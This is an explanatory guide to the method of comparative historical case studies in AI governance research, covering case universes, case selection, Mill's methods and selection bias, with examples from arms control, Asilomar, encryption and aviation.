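# Comparative Historical Case Studies in AI Governance Research: How They Are Done and How to Judge Them

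## What a comparative historical case study is and why AI researchers use it

A comparative historical case study examines a few past events or institutions of the same kind. The researcher asks the same questions about each and uses the differences between them to explain why things turned out as they did. Political scientists have long studied wars, revolutions and arms treaties in this way. AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and agreements by which governments and companies try to steer artificial intelligence. Researchers in this field use the method to draw lessons from the history of older technologies. They study, for example, how states came to inspect one another's nuclear facilities, how biologists restrained their own experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), and how civil aviation became safe.

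Researchers study historical cases because AI governance has little record of its own. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI after little more than a year, too soon for anyone to learn what it would have done. Researchers also can't assign arms treaties to rival states at random, as they would assign a drug to patients in a medical trial. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make the same contrast with medicine in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They argue that while the science of AI is immature, officials should count historical cases as evidence, alongside modelling and simulation. This is partly because measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

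AI may be unlike any earlier technology, but the imperfect fit of any one precedent is a reason to compare several. Bommasani and colleagues concede that no two episodes of technological change are entirely parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on verifying how AI developers use their chips, cites a researcher named Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found none of them a perfect fit. George and Bennett (2005), in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, describe a method that political scientists devised to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy when they faced something new.

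### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a researcher wants to know which past technologies had working inspection regimes, and why. The question matters for AI because many proposed treaties would need a way to check what a rival is building.

A case is one bounded instance of the thing under study, which here is an arms agreement. In *Case Studies*, Levy (2008) stresses the words "instance of" and says the central question about any case study is what its case is a case of. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, is a case of an agreement without inspectors, of a total ban, and of a treaty that one party secretly broke. Someone studying bans would want different facts about it from someone studying inspections.

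The case universe is the full set of instances to which a study's claim is meant to apply. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. Wassenaar falls outside a universe defined as "agreements by which states limit their own weapons". Broadening the universe to "security agreements" would include it and make inspection look rarer, because Wassenaar has no inspectors.

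The outcome is the result the study tries to explain, which here is whether the agreement had a working inspection regime. Wasil and colleagues give these facts about the other four.

| Agreement | Formal inspections? | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran ran a secret programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
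| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Yes, by each party on the other's territory | Russia halted inspections in August 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme, which defectors exposed |

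The researcher has to define "working" before sorting these agreements. If it means that inspectors had a right to visit and did so, every agreement but the biological one qualifies, though START qualifies only for certain years. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of the series, in February 2023, and the treaty's term ran to February 2026 after a five-year extension, which CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. If "working" means that inspectors uncover cheating, the nuclear and biological treaties differ less, since outsiders exposed both Iran's nuclear programme and the Soviet biological one. Of the two treaties, though, only the nuclear one had inspectors to send afterwards. IAEA inspectors went in and found Iran in violation, and the agency reported this to the UN Security Council.

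A condition is a feature of a case that may help to produce the outcome; researchers who work with statistics call it an independent variable. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) suggest one possible condition for arms control. Monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to show that the state is complying, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. This condition can be called tolerable access. It seems to fit the biological case, where the United States rejected a proposed verification method for fear of exposing proprietary information. However, a researcher who infers that access was tolerable from the fact that states let inspectors in has only renamed the outcome, so the condition and the outcome will match in every case. The condition needs separate evidence, such as what military staffs wrote about the risks of inspection before anyone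 signed.

Other conditions may also explain why the cases differ. Dual use, meaning that a technology has both civilian and military applications, cannot explain the differences by its presence alone, because almost all technology is dual use to some degree, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. In their account, dual use matters because it limits information when states design an agreement. A study that recorded only technical features would also miss any political causes. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

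A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. An inspection regime that worked despite intolerable access would count against the claim that tolerable access is necessary for inspections to work, while an agreement with tolerable access but no working inspections would count against the claim that it is sufficient. Levy notes that even a single case can sharply lower confidence in either kind of claim, though not disprove it, provided the researcher has measured the condition and the outcome accurately. A single case can't do the same for a claim that tolerable access makes working inspections somewhat more likely.

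Research on four agreements is small-N, meaning that it studies a small number of cases (N) in depth. Large-N research covers enough cases for statistical analysis. Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare in history, so a study of agreements will have a small N. To get a large N, a researcher would have to redefine the case, perhaps as each pair of rival states in each year, and most of those pairs made no agreement. The standard complaint about small-N work is that it has more possible causes than cases. Levy recounts that the psychologist Donald Campbell made this complaint in 1966 but withdrew it in 1975, having come to think that a theory about one case has dozens of implications that a researcher can check separately, so that one case provides many observations.

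### Three uses of a case

A researcher can use a case to suggest a hypothesis, test one, or illustrate a view they already hold. George and Bennett, who list six research objectives, want authors to state which one they are pursuing, because readers otherwise cannot tell a test from a preliminary probe. A short discussion of the IAEA could serve any of these purposes, but it would need different evidence to be convincing for each one.

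To suggest a hypothesis, a case needs accurate detail and some feature the researcher had not thought of, but it need not be typical. Levy observes that this kind of work has few rules for choosing cases, and that researchers often start with extreme ones, where they expect a cause to be easiest to see. Ord (2022), who studied the making of the atomic bomb for its bearing on AI, uses the case only to suggest ideas. Ord advises reading the history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", a source of hints about dangers and strategies, and not as a map. More cases are not always better at this stage, because a case that helped to build a hypothesis cannot also be used to test it. When only a handful of cases exist, a researcher can easily use them all up.

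Testing a theory requires evidence that could have contradicted it. George and Bennett rule out deriving a theory from a set of data and then claiming to test it on the same data, although new facts from the same case may be enough. The first lesson Wasil and colleagues drew from the five agreements they studied was that verification mechanisms are essential. This lesson can't be tested on those agreements, because it was drawn from them, but it can be tested on other cases. In *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre notes that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no inspection regimes, only a duty on states to be open about destroying their stockpiles, and that some successful bans have had no verification at all. If "essential" means necessary for success, one successful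 ban without verification is enough to disprove the claim.

Wasil and colleagues could reply that their claim rests on AI's potential strategic value, and landmines do not decide wars. That is fair, but it limits the relevant cases to agreements over weapons of great military value, so the claim has to be tested on those. Poison gas in the Second World War would be a good test case. Germany and Britain refrained from gassing each other's forces even though no inspectors checked their stocks, and Scharre attributes such restraint to fear of retaliation in kind. Whether that counts as a success without verification depends on how the researcher defines the outcome, and the definition should be fixed before the research begins. Levy similarly recommends that researchers write down beforehand what evidence they would expect to find under each rival explanation, and what finding would make them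 abandon their own.

Illustration is the least demanding use of a case study. Levy describes illustrative case studies as brief accounts that give the reader a feel for an argument and identify at least one instance of it. If the account is true and is an instance of what the author claims, it shows that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Much writing on AI governance uses cases this way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that some authors use it mainly to frame a strategic argument or to motivate a proposal. One example is "Chips for Peace", a plan modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" for sharing and restricting AI technology. This is fine as long as readers don't mistake the illustration for a test of the argument.

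Two early studies tested popular historical examples. One examined the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists met to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. People often cite the conference as proof that scientists can spot a danger early and act. Grace (2015) checked this story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* of June 2015, the dangers that worried the biologists were fairly immediate rather than long-term, and turned out to be effectively nonexistent. The conference appears to have improved laboratory safety. It also plausibly averted regulation, which is a success only if one thinks such research is better off without it.

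Grace's other subject was Leó Szilárd, the physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons and tried to limit the danger. MIRI's *New report* of October 2015 describes a mixed record here too. Szilárd's secret patent on the chain reaction neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the army's attention. He did persuade colleagues to withhold sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper and several powers started weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked the conclusions of either study. Even so, the studies give researchers reason to examine Asilomar and Szilárd in detail before citing them.

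### From single studies to commissioned sets

Grace's two studies of 2015 each examined one episode to see whether it held lessons for AI. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, then listed past efforts to reduce risk and judged how well each fitted a defined reference class, which is close to what this field calls a case universe. The nuclear literature alone grew to the 43 works in Hatz's review, and its focus moved from the first years of the bomb to later treaties and regulators. Hatz suspects that the most relevant analogy may shift faster than researchers can finish their work. Comparison across several cases also became more common. Wasil and colleagues, for example, examined purpose, powers, governance and non-compliance in each of their five agreements. Funders began to commission sets of case studies, including one of several dozen on safety and welfare standards in other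 industries. By 2025 the practice had reached government advice, in the California document. Newer work is also more open about its methods. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), on making AI rules and technical standards compatible, explains why its authors used case studies, how they selected them, what criteria they applied and where the method falls short.

### The steps of a study

George and Bennett divide a study into three phases: designing it, carrying out each case study, and using the findings to answer the original question. They expect researchers to go back and forth between phases. In finer steps, and with AI as the destination, the order is this:

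1. Frame the question: decide what to compare, and define the outcome and the case universe.
2. Select the cases.
3. Write one set of questions and ask it of every case.
4. Gather the historical evidence.
5. Code the evidence, turning it into a value for each condition and outcome.
6. Trace the causes inside each case.
7. Judge what would have happened otherwise.
8. Look for patterns across the cases, by set logic or by statistics.
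9. Check whether the finding carries over to AI.

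## Deciding what to compare: whole technologies, single episodes or mechanisms

Researchers framing a historical question must decide what to compare AI with. People have likened it to fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. In *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas reviews how such comparisons shape regulators' agendas and the responses of legislatures and courts. A historical study needs a more definite unit of comparison, which can be a whole technology, an episode from a technology's history, or a mechanism, meaning a single causal process that might also work in other settings.

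The claim that AI is like nuclear weapons is a whole-technology analogy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases the analogy on consequences, since both technologies carry irreversible risks and can serve peaceful or harmful ends. It concludes that AI governance should prioritize audits, incident reporting, tracking of computing power and export controls, though it accepts that AI spreads far more easily. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), think the differences outweigh the similarities, because tens of firms and countries are developing AI. They would rather policymakers studied cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. Listing more similarities and differences wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the lists don't show which ones matter. For example, the fact that uranium is radioactive and AI is not has little bearing on who should pay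 for an accident, but a lot on whether an inspector can find something hidden.

An episode is narrower than a whole technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. They report in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". An episode has a beginning, an end and named people who made decisions, so a historian can check who did what and in what order. But Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this episode happened only once and that the surviving record may be biased.

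Comparing mechanisms takes even less from the historical case. One example is control of a scarce physical input, where a few suppliers sell only to buyers who accept their terms. Some researchers apply this logic to AI chips, while granting that chips are harder to detect than uranium. The mechanism here is what suppliers and buyers do in response to scarcity, which is itself a condition. Falleti and Lynch (2009), in *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis*, define mechanisms as portable concepts that explain how and why a cause contributes to an outcome in a given context. In one of their examples, people take the number of others doing something as a sign that it is worth doing. That process can drive a bank run, doctors' adoption of a new drug and the growth of a political movement, which have little else in common.

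### How much likeness a lesson needs

Critics of nuclear comparisons usually argue that AI and nuclear technology differ too much. Drawing on a review of 43 works, Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison don't require close similarity. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, using terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace" alongside "artificial intelligence", then followed up reference lists. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly enough to include deterrence and Cold War arms races. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without properly engaging with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations, or that argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

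These rules suit a review of lessons, but they favour authors who found one. Someone who studied nuclear history and concluded that it offered AI policy no guidance would probably have made no recommendation, so the review would have excluded their work. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but not of how often it helps or whether the lessons are right.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

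1. **Early development and governance.** Ord, for example, found that Soviet spying undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Ord therefore rejects plans to put off AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive.
2. **International security and strategy.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapt mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attack because each could destroy the other. In their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states refrain from a bid for dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure.
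3. **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors discuss an "IAEA for AI". Hickey (2024) draws on the treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and argues that verification will need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones.
4. **Domestic safety regulation.** Trout (2024) examines the rules on who pays for a nuclear accident as a precedent for catastrophic AI losses.

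"The nuclear analogy" therefore covers many comparisons, and showing that the IAEA is a poor model for AI does not weaken the proposal about liability.

Hatz's central finding is that authors look to nuclear history for more than institutions to copy. They also draw on it for concepts for analysing strategy, warnings about what fails, and bold options that might otherwise seem unthinkable. Hatz argues that these three uses need some common ground, but less than copying an institution does.

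The concept of mutual deterrence helps an analyst ask what each side fears, whatever the weapons, but it isn't enough to predict that a state will hold back. In the nuclear case, that prediction depends on neither side being able to escape retaliation. In the AI case, it depends on rivals noticing a bid for dominance in time and being able to disrupt it. If they can't, the AI case has little in common with the nuclear one.

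A historical case needs to resemble AI even less if it is used only to suggest bold options. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, so a proposal of that kind can at least reach heads of government. Some authors also claim that transformative technologies open brief windows in which ambitious plans become politically viable. That causal claim depends on what opened the window in the 1940s, which is usually said to be the shock of the bomb. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. It took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority.

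The argument is weakest for warnings. Someone who warns that an approach failed before and would fail again assumes that the cause of the failure is also present in AI. Ord's warning depends on key ideas leaking from AI laboratories about as fast as they leaked from the bomb programme. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), warns that unbridled competition in AI will hasten the spread of unsafe technology, as the nuclear arms race suggests. That follows only if the damage came from competition itself rather than from something peculiar to the Cold War. Authors also disagree about why the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control, failed. Some attribute its failure largely to Cold War tension, and others to a Soviet belief that it would lock in American dominance.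 The cause matters for AI because the drafters of a treaty could make its terms fairer but could do little about tension between rival powers.

In one respect, a case used as a warning needs to resemble AI less closely than a case used as a template. A successful policy may have depended on five conditions, and anyone who copies it needs all five. A failed policy may have lacked only one, so the warning applies if AI lacks that condition too, though the researcher still has to identify the condition correctly.

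The same goes for the conclusion that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, which Hatz also counts as a useful lesson. One common argument for it, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none, rests on a mistake about nuclear history. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where the line was, and that the line itself was set through political, legal and technical negotiation.

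### What a comparison of whole technologies can show

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering with generative AI. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the report as the first in a series called "What Is AI Like?". Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to borrow from the way they were governed, and also because they differ from one another. The report compares them on these characteristics, among others:

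| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Dual use? | Hard for new developers to enter? | Physical assets that can be controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer identifies three themes: governance needs lasting agreement on norms, physical assets are easier to govern than software or knowledge, and public and private bodies have to work together. Encryption illustrates all three. The US National Security Agency had tried to obstruct academic work on cryptography, but in 1979 it began to consult academics, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research. The agreement broke down over the next two decades, as businesses increasingly needed strong encryption and the government kept restricting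 exports. The restrictions probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it. They also led engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, which left security holes for years.

Vermeer's advice depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear regime may suit it. If it poses little risk, privately led governance like the internet's may be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, the governance of genetic engineering is the better model, and the history of encryption is a warning against aggressive controls. Comparing whole technologies is sensible here because it gives policymakers a short list of facts about AI to watch.

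The comparison can't show which characteristic made the difference. In the table, encryption and genetic engineering differ in both dual use and controllable assets. Either might explain why early restraint in genetic engineering went better, and so might many factors outside the table. The entries also depend on how broadly each technology is defined. Genetic engineering counts as not dual use partly because Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject.

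A deeper problem is that governance of the same technology can succeed at one time and fail at another. In the 1970s biologists everywhere observed a voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations and despite earlier calls from scientists for a moratorium. Encryption policy also worked for a while and then stopped working. A characteristic of the technology that stayed the same can't explain a change in the outcome. Vermeer attributes the change to a weakening of consensus as commercial interests grew and, in gene editing, as ethical questions drew in more people. This explanation comes from comparing periods within one technology, so some of the best evidence in Vermeer's report concerns episodes rather than whole technologies.

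### Borrowing a mechanism

Researchers who evaluate aid programmes also have to judge whether a result from one place will hold in another. In *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017), Bates and Glennerster argue that researchers should carry over the mechanism rather than the programme. In rural India, a charity gave parents a kilogram of lentils each time they brought their child to a vaccination camp, and a set of metal plates when the child completed the schedule. Around these camps, 39 percent of children were fully immunised, compared with 6 percent in the comparison communities. Lentils may not appeal to parents elsewhere, but trials in several countries support the general finding that small changes in cost strongly affect whether people take up preventive care.

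Comparing mechanisms gives AI researchers more cases to study. There is only one IAEA, but suppliers in many industries have tried to impose conditions on buyers. It also turns some disputes over analogies into questions of fact. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They say AI has no such input, and researchers can check that claim against evidence on smuggling and rival production. Horowitz and Kahn then return to the kind of analogy they reject, recommending the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration as models without explaining what made either one work.

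The main objection to borrowing mechanisms is that they may not work outside their original setting. Falleti and Lynch argue that the outcome depends on how a mechanism interacts with its context, so the same mechanism can produce different results. Bates and Glennerster describe a programme in Kenya in which pupils watched a ten-minute video and saw figures on the high rates of HIV among older men. Over the next year, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 percent, probably because the girls had not known that older men were riskier. When Rwanda's government asked about adopting the programme, a two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls already knew this. The girls also greatly overestimated how many men of any age had HIV, so accurate figures might have made them less careful, and the researchers advised against the programme.

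In AI governance, the missing condition may well be political. A study that takes only inspection from the nuclear case may omit the reasons states let inspectors in. Röhrlich recounts that states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. President Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA offered a share in civilian nuclear technology, and it also served to legitimise that technology and to shape the new world order.

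The researcher can meet this objection by including the relevant features of the setting in the mechanism. Falleti and Lynch argue that two contexts need to match only in the features likely to affect how the mechanism works. "Suppliers of a scarce input can impose inspections" is too loose because it omits why buyers would agree. A version that mentions uranium and the Cold War is too narrow to apply to anything else. A useful version falls between the two: suppliers can impose inspections when they are few, they act together, and buyers gain more from the input than they lose by admitting inspectors. A researcher can check each condition for AI. The evidence will still be thinner than in development economics, where a mechanism may have been tested in many randomised trials rather than observed in two or three treaties.

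### Rewriting a question about aviation

The question "What does aviation teach us about AI?" is too broad to answer with evidence. It doesn't specify an outcome, and aviation includes aircraft certification, pilot licensing, crash investigation and international standards, so the lesson might differ depending on which of these we study.

The researcher could start with an outcome, such as how quickly an industry corrects a hazard after someone has noticed it. The next choice is a mechanism that might speed this up. Incident reporting is a good candidate, and some of the authors in Hatz's review have already looked to aviation and nuclear power for lessons on it. Spelled out, the mechanism has several steps. A pilot or engineer notices a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not. They report it because they do not expect punishment. Analysts see that the same thing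 has happened elsewhere, someone with authority orders a correction, and the hazard becomes rarer. The new question might read:

*Among industries where accidents are rare but severe, did those that protected staff who reported near misses correct hazards faster than those that did not, and did this depend on a regulator's power to order corrections?*

Aviation is now one case among several, and the answer would be no if hazards lasted just as long after an industry introduced protection as before, or if industries without protection improved equally fast. The clause about regulators covers the part of the political setting most likely to matter, because a report achieves little if nobody has to act on it.

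As in Rwanda, the researcher can make a quick check before starting the larger study. If staff at AI companies already report near misses freely, but the companies leave the hazards in place for commercial reasons, protecting staff who report would change little. The researcher would do better to study how regulators gained the power to order corrections.

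## Selecting the cases

The question about near misses applies to industries where accidents are rare but severe. A researcher can study only a few of these industries in depth, and the choice might change the answer. It helps to work in a fixed order: define the case universe, list the candidates, write down the rules for including them, and only then choose cases that suit the purpose of the study.

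Defining the universe of cases is hard. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, points out that advice on choosing cases tends to assume that researchers already know the whole population, which is a big assumption for subjects such as protests or new political parties. The same is true of weapons that governments considered banning. Ready-made lists tend to leave out the cases that failed. A list of treaties in force omits the Baruch Plan, so even a random sample from it will include no failed negotiations. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, imagines a military innovation that sixteenth-century states needed in order to survive. Every state that lasted until the eighteenth century would have it, so a researcher who sampled only those states would find no evidence that it mattered. Vaynman and Volpe avoided this problem by listing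 weapons technologies rather than treaties.

Researchers have to set the inclusion rules before they look at the results, because someone who already knows that reporting made little difference in an industry can always find a reason to exclude it. For the near-miss question, one rule might be that accident records exist for the ten years before and the ten years after an industry began to protect staff who report near misses. Researchers will already know how the famous cases turned out, but they can at least record when they wrote the rules and ask someone else to apply them.

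Choosing only a few cases at random can produce a very unrepresentative sample. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, showed this with a simulation. They took a variable that ran from 0 to 1 with a true average of 0.5, and drew 500 random samples of a thousand cases and 500 of only five. The five-case samples were right on average, but their individual averages had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for the large samples. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* reports better results for random sampling, which generally did better than most of the nine methods it simulated. So did choosing diverse cases (which cover the full range of a condition or outcome) and influential ones (which most affect a statistical result). Those simulations concern estimates of the size of a cause's effect, which few studies of four or five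 treaties attempt.

### Mill's methods and the designs built on them

Most deliberate comparisons are based on two methods from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), both of which work by ruling out possible causes. In the method of agreement, the researcher takes cases that share an outcome and looks for the one other condition they share. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it and looks for the one condition on which they differ.

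*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) uses "self-governance" to mean coordination by private actors, with little government involvement, on problems not obviously related to profit. Its cases include the physicists who withheld nuclear research from Germany and the biologists who met at Asilomar.

| Condition | Physicists, 1939–40 | Biologists, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
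| World war under way or close | Yes | No |
| Threat of government regulation | No | Yes |
| Danger seemed real | Yes | Yes |
| Small field | Yes | Yes |
| Support from journals | Yes | Yes |
| Support from eminent scientists | Yes | Yes |
| **Outcome: effort succeeded** | Yes | Yes |

This is a most-different design, which applies the method of agreement to cases chosen to be as unlike as possible. War and the threat of regulation can't be necessary for success, because each was absent from one of the two successful efforts. Four candidate causes remain, and if a third effort succeeded in a large field, that would rule out another. Seawright and Gerring think the design can conclusively rule out necessary causes but provides only weak evidence that any remaining candidate is the cause.

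A most-similar design applies the method of difference to cases that are as alike as possible. Loke describes two efforts to reduce the risk of bioterrorism, one by researchers in synthetic biology, who engineer organisms, and the other by companies that make DNA to order.

| Condition | Synthetic biology researchers | DNA manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Yes | Yes |
| Public alarm after the 2001 anthrax attacks | Yes | Yes |
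| Threat of US regulation | Yes | Yes |
| Support from gatekeepers | No | Yes |
| **Outcome: effort succeeded** | No | Yes |

Gatekeepers are those who can decide who is in or out of a field, such as journals and major customers. Large pharmaceutical companies pressed the DNA manufacturers to screen their orders and customers, and the manufacturers agreed on standards. The researchers had no such support from gatekeepers and their effort failed, which suggests that gatekeepers made the difference.

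### Where the comparisons go wrong

Loke also reports that four companies controlled 80 percent of the market for synthetic DNA, which the second table leaves out. Four companies can agree on rules more easily than a scattered research community can, with or without pressure from customers. The encyclopedia entry *Mill's Methods of Induction* explains that eliminative reasoning is valid only if the true cause is among the candidates at the start. Adding a row for market concentration would fix the omission, but the two cases would then differ in more than one respect. *Negative Case Selection* (Mikkelsen 2017) notes that researchers often can't find a suitably similar case.

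Concentration and pressure may also have worked together. Pressure from customers might have failed with a hundred small manufacturers, and the four large ones might have done nothing without that pressure. If so, neither condition caused the outcome on its own, and the comparison gives no reason to expect gatekeepers to succeed in an industry with more firms.

The first table has a different weakness, which is that it eliminates the threat of regulation as a cause even though Loke reports that avoiding regulation by outsiders was a large motive at Asilomar. The physicists were responding to the war. The threat of regulation and the war may both be real causes that separately led to the same outcome, but a researcher looking for a single shared condition would discard them both. *Selecting Cases for Comparative Sequential Analysis* argues that researchers can adapt Mill's designs to processes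 in which order and pace matter, but not to outcomes that can come about in several ways.

Researchers who use elimination also treat each case as separate evidence. After 2001, biology journals, synthetic biologists and DNA manufacturers were all reacting to the same attacks and run of American laws and reports. If all three had succeeded, a researcher who counted three confirmations would have counted one shock three times. Regimes that copy one another raise the same problem, so the researcher can check who had read whose rules and treat close copies as a single case.

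### Choosing a case by its relation to a theory

Researchers also pick single cases, whose value depends on what researchers already believe about the larger set of cases. Seawright and Gerring describe typical, deviant and extreme cases, among others. Levy adds most-likely and least-likely cases.

| Type of case | What marks it out | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | It fits a known pattern closely | To see how a cause produces its effect |
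| Deviant | It contradicts the pattern | To find a cause that the theory lacks |
| Extreme | Its condition or outcome is far from the average | To get ideas when there is little theory |
| Most-likely | The theory should hold here if anywhere | To weaken the theory, if it fails |
| Least-likely | The theory has every reason to fail here | To strengthen the theory, if it holds |

When data exist on many cases, a researcher can identify some of these types by calculation. Seawright and Gerring illustrate this with the tendency of rich countries to be democratic. A typical country is close to the level of democracy that its wealth predicts, and a deviant one, such as Singapore, is far from it. A researcher can identify an extreme case without a theory, by measuring its distance from the average. On a scale from −10 to +10, the average country in 1995 scored 2.76, with a standard deviation of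 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia scored −10, so each was (10 + 2.76) ÷ 6.92 = 1.84 standard deviations below the average.

A case is deviant only relative to a particular theory, and it stops being deviant once the researcher adds the cause that explains it to the theory. The search for that cause may also yield nothing useful. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, warn that a case can look deviant because of measurement error or many small influences, or for a reason that applies to no other case.

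The physicists of 1939 were a most-likely case for the theory that scientists will restrain themselves if their field is small, the danger is plain and respected colleagues ask them to. Joliot-Curie published anyway. His refusal counts heavily against the theory, more than a refusal in a large and complacent field would. Restraint took hold only after the US National Academy of Sciences, with the journals' support, organised a system for withholding sensitive papers.

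The START treaties might serve as a least-likely case for the theory that rivals will accept inspectors when both gain from the information. The United States and the Soviet Union had a great deal to hide, yet they let inspectors in. If a theory holds in the hardest setting, it should also hold in easier ones. Bennett and Elman recall that Levy calls this reasoning the "Sinatra inference", after the singer of "New York, New York". But the inference depends on the judgement that the case was unlikely. Two powers with similar arsenals and decades of negotiating experience may have been better placed to accept inspectors than most rivals.

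### Why successes alone are not enough

Many scholars have tried to explain why a few developing countries grew so fast. They usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, saw that all five governments kept workers under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes objects that they did not check whether slow-growing countries repressed labour too.

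To test whether repressing labour speeds economic growth, Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (workers could organise and strike freely) to 4 (the government banned or wholly controlled unions, or violence against workers was very severe). Geddes compared these scores with growth in national income per head between 1960 and 1982. In the wider sample, repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes grants that this simple test can't disprove the theory, since other variables might be hiding a real effect.

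Researchers can make the same mistake without choosing cases by outcome. Within East Asia, repression was associated with faster growth and accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing countries from that region in effect meant choosing fast-growing ones. A study limited to technology regimes with good published histories would have the same problem if historians prefer to write about regimes that worked.

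Even if five successful safety regimes all had the backing of respected experts, failed regimes may have had it too, and looking only at the successes can't show whether they did. AI Impacts' collection of technologies that people held back from, for example, shows that restraint happens, but a collection of that kind can't by itself show what causes it.

A study's end date can also select for success. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that competing groups in Chile would come to see that pushing up prices was futile. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and Geddes shows that later figures don't support his argument. A history of American encryption policy that stopped in the early 1980s would likewise have recorded a successful compromise between the National Security Agency and academics.

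### Finding negative cases that matter

Researchers who add failures must choose which ones to include, because an outcome fails to occur almost everywhere. Umbrella makers, for example, have never held a conference like Asilomar, but studying them would not help explain why scientists did. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to use only negative cases in which the outcome was possible.

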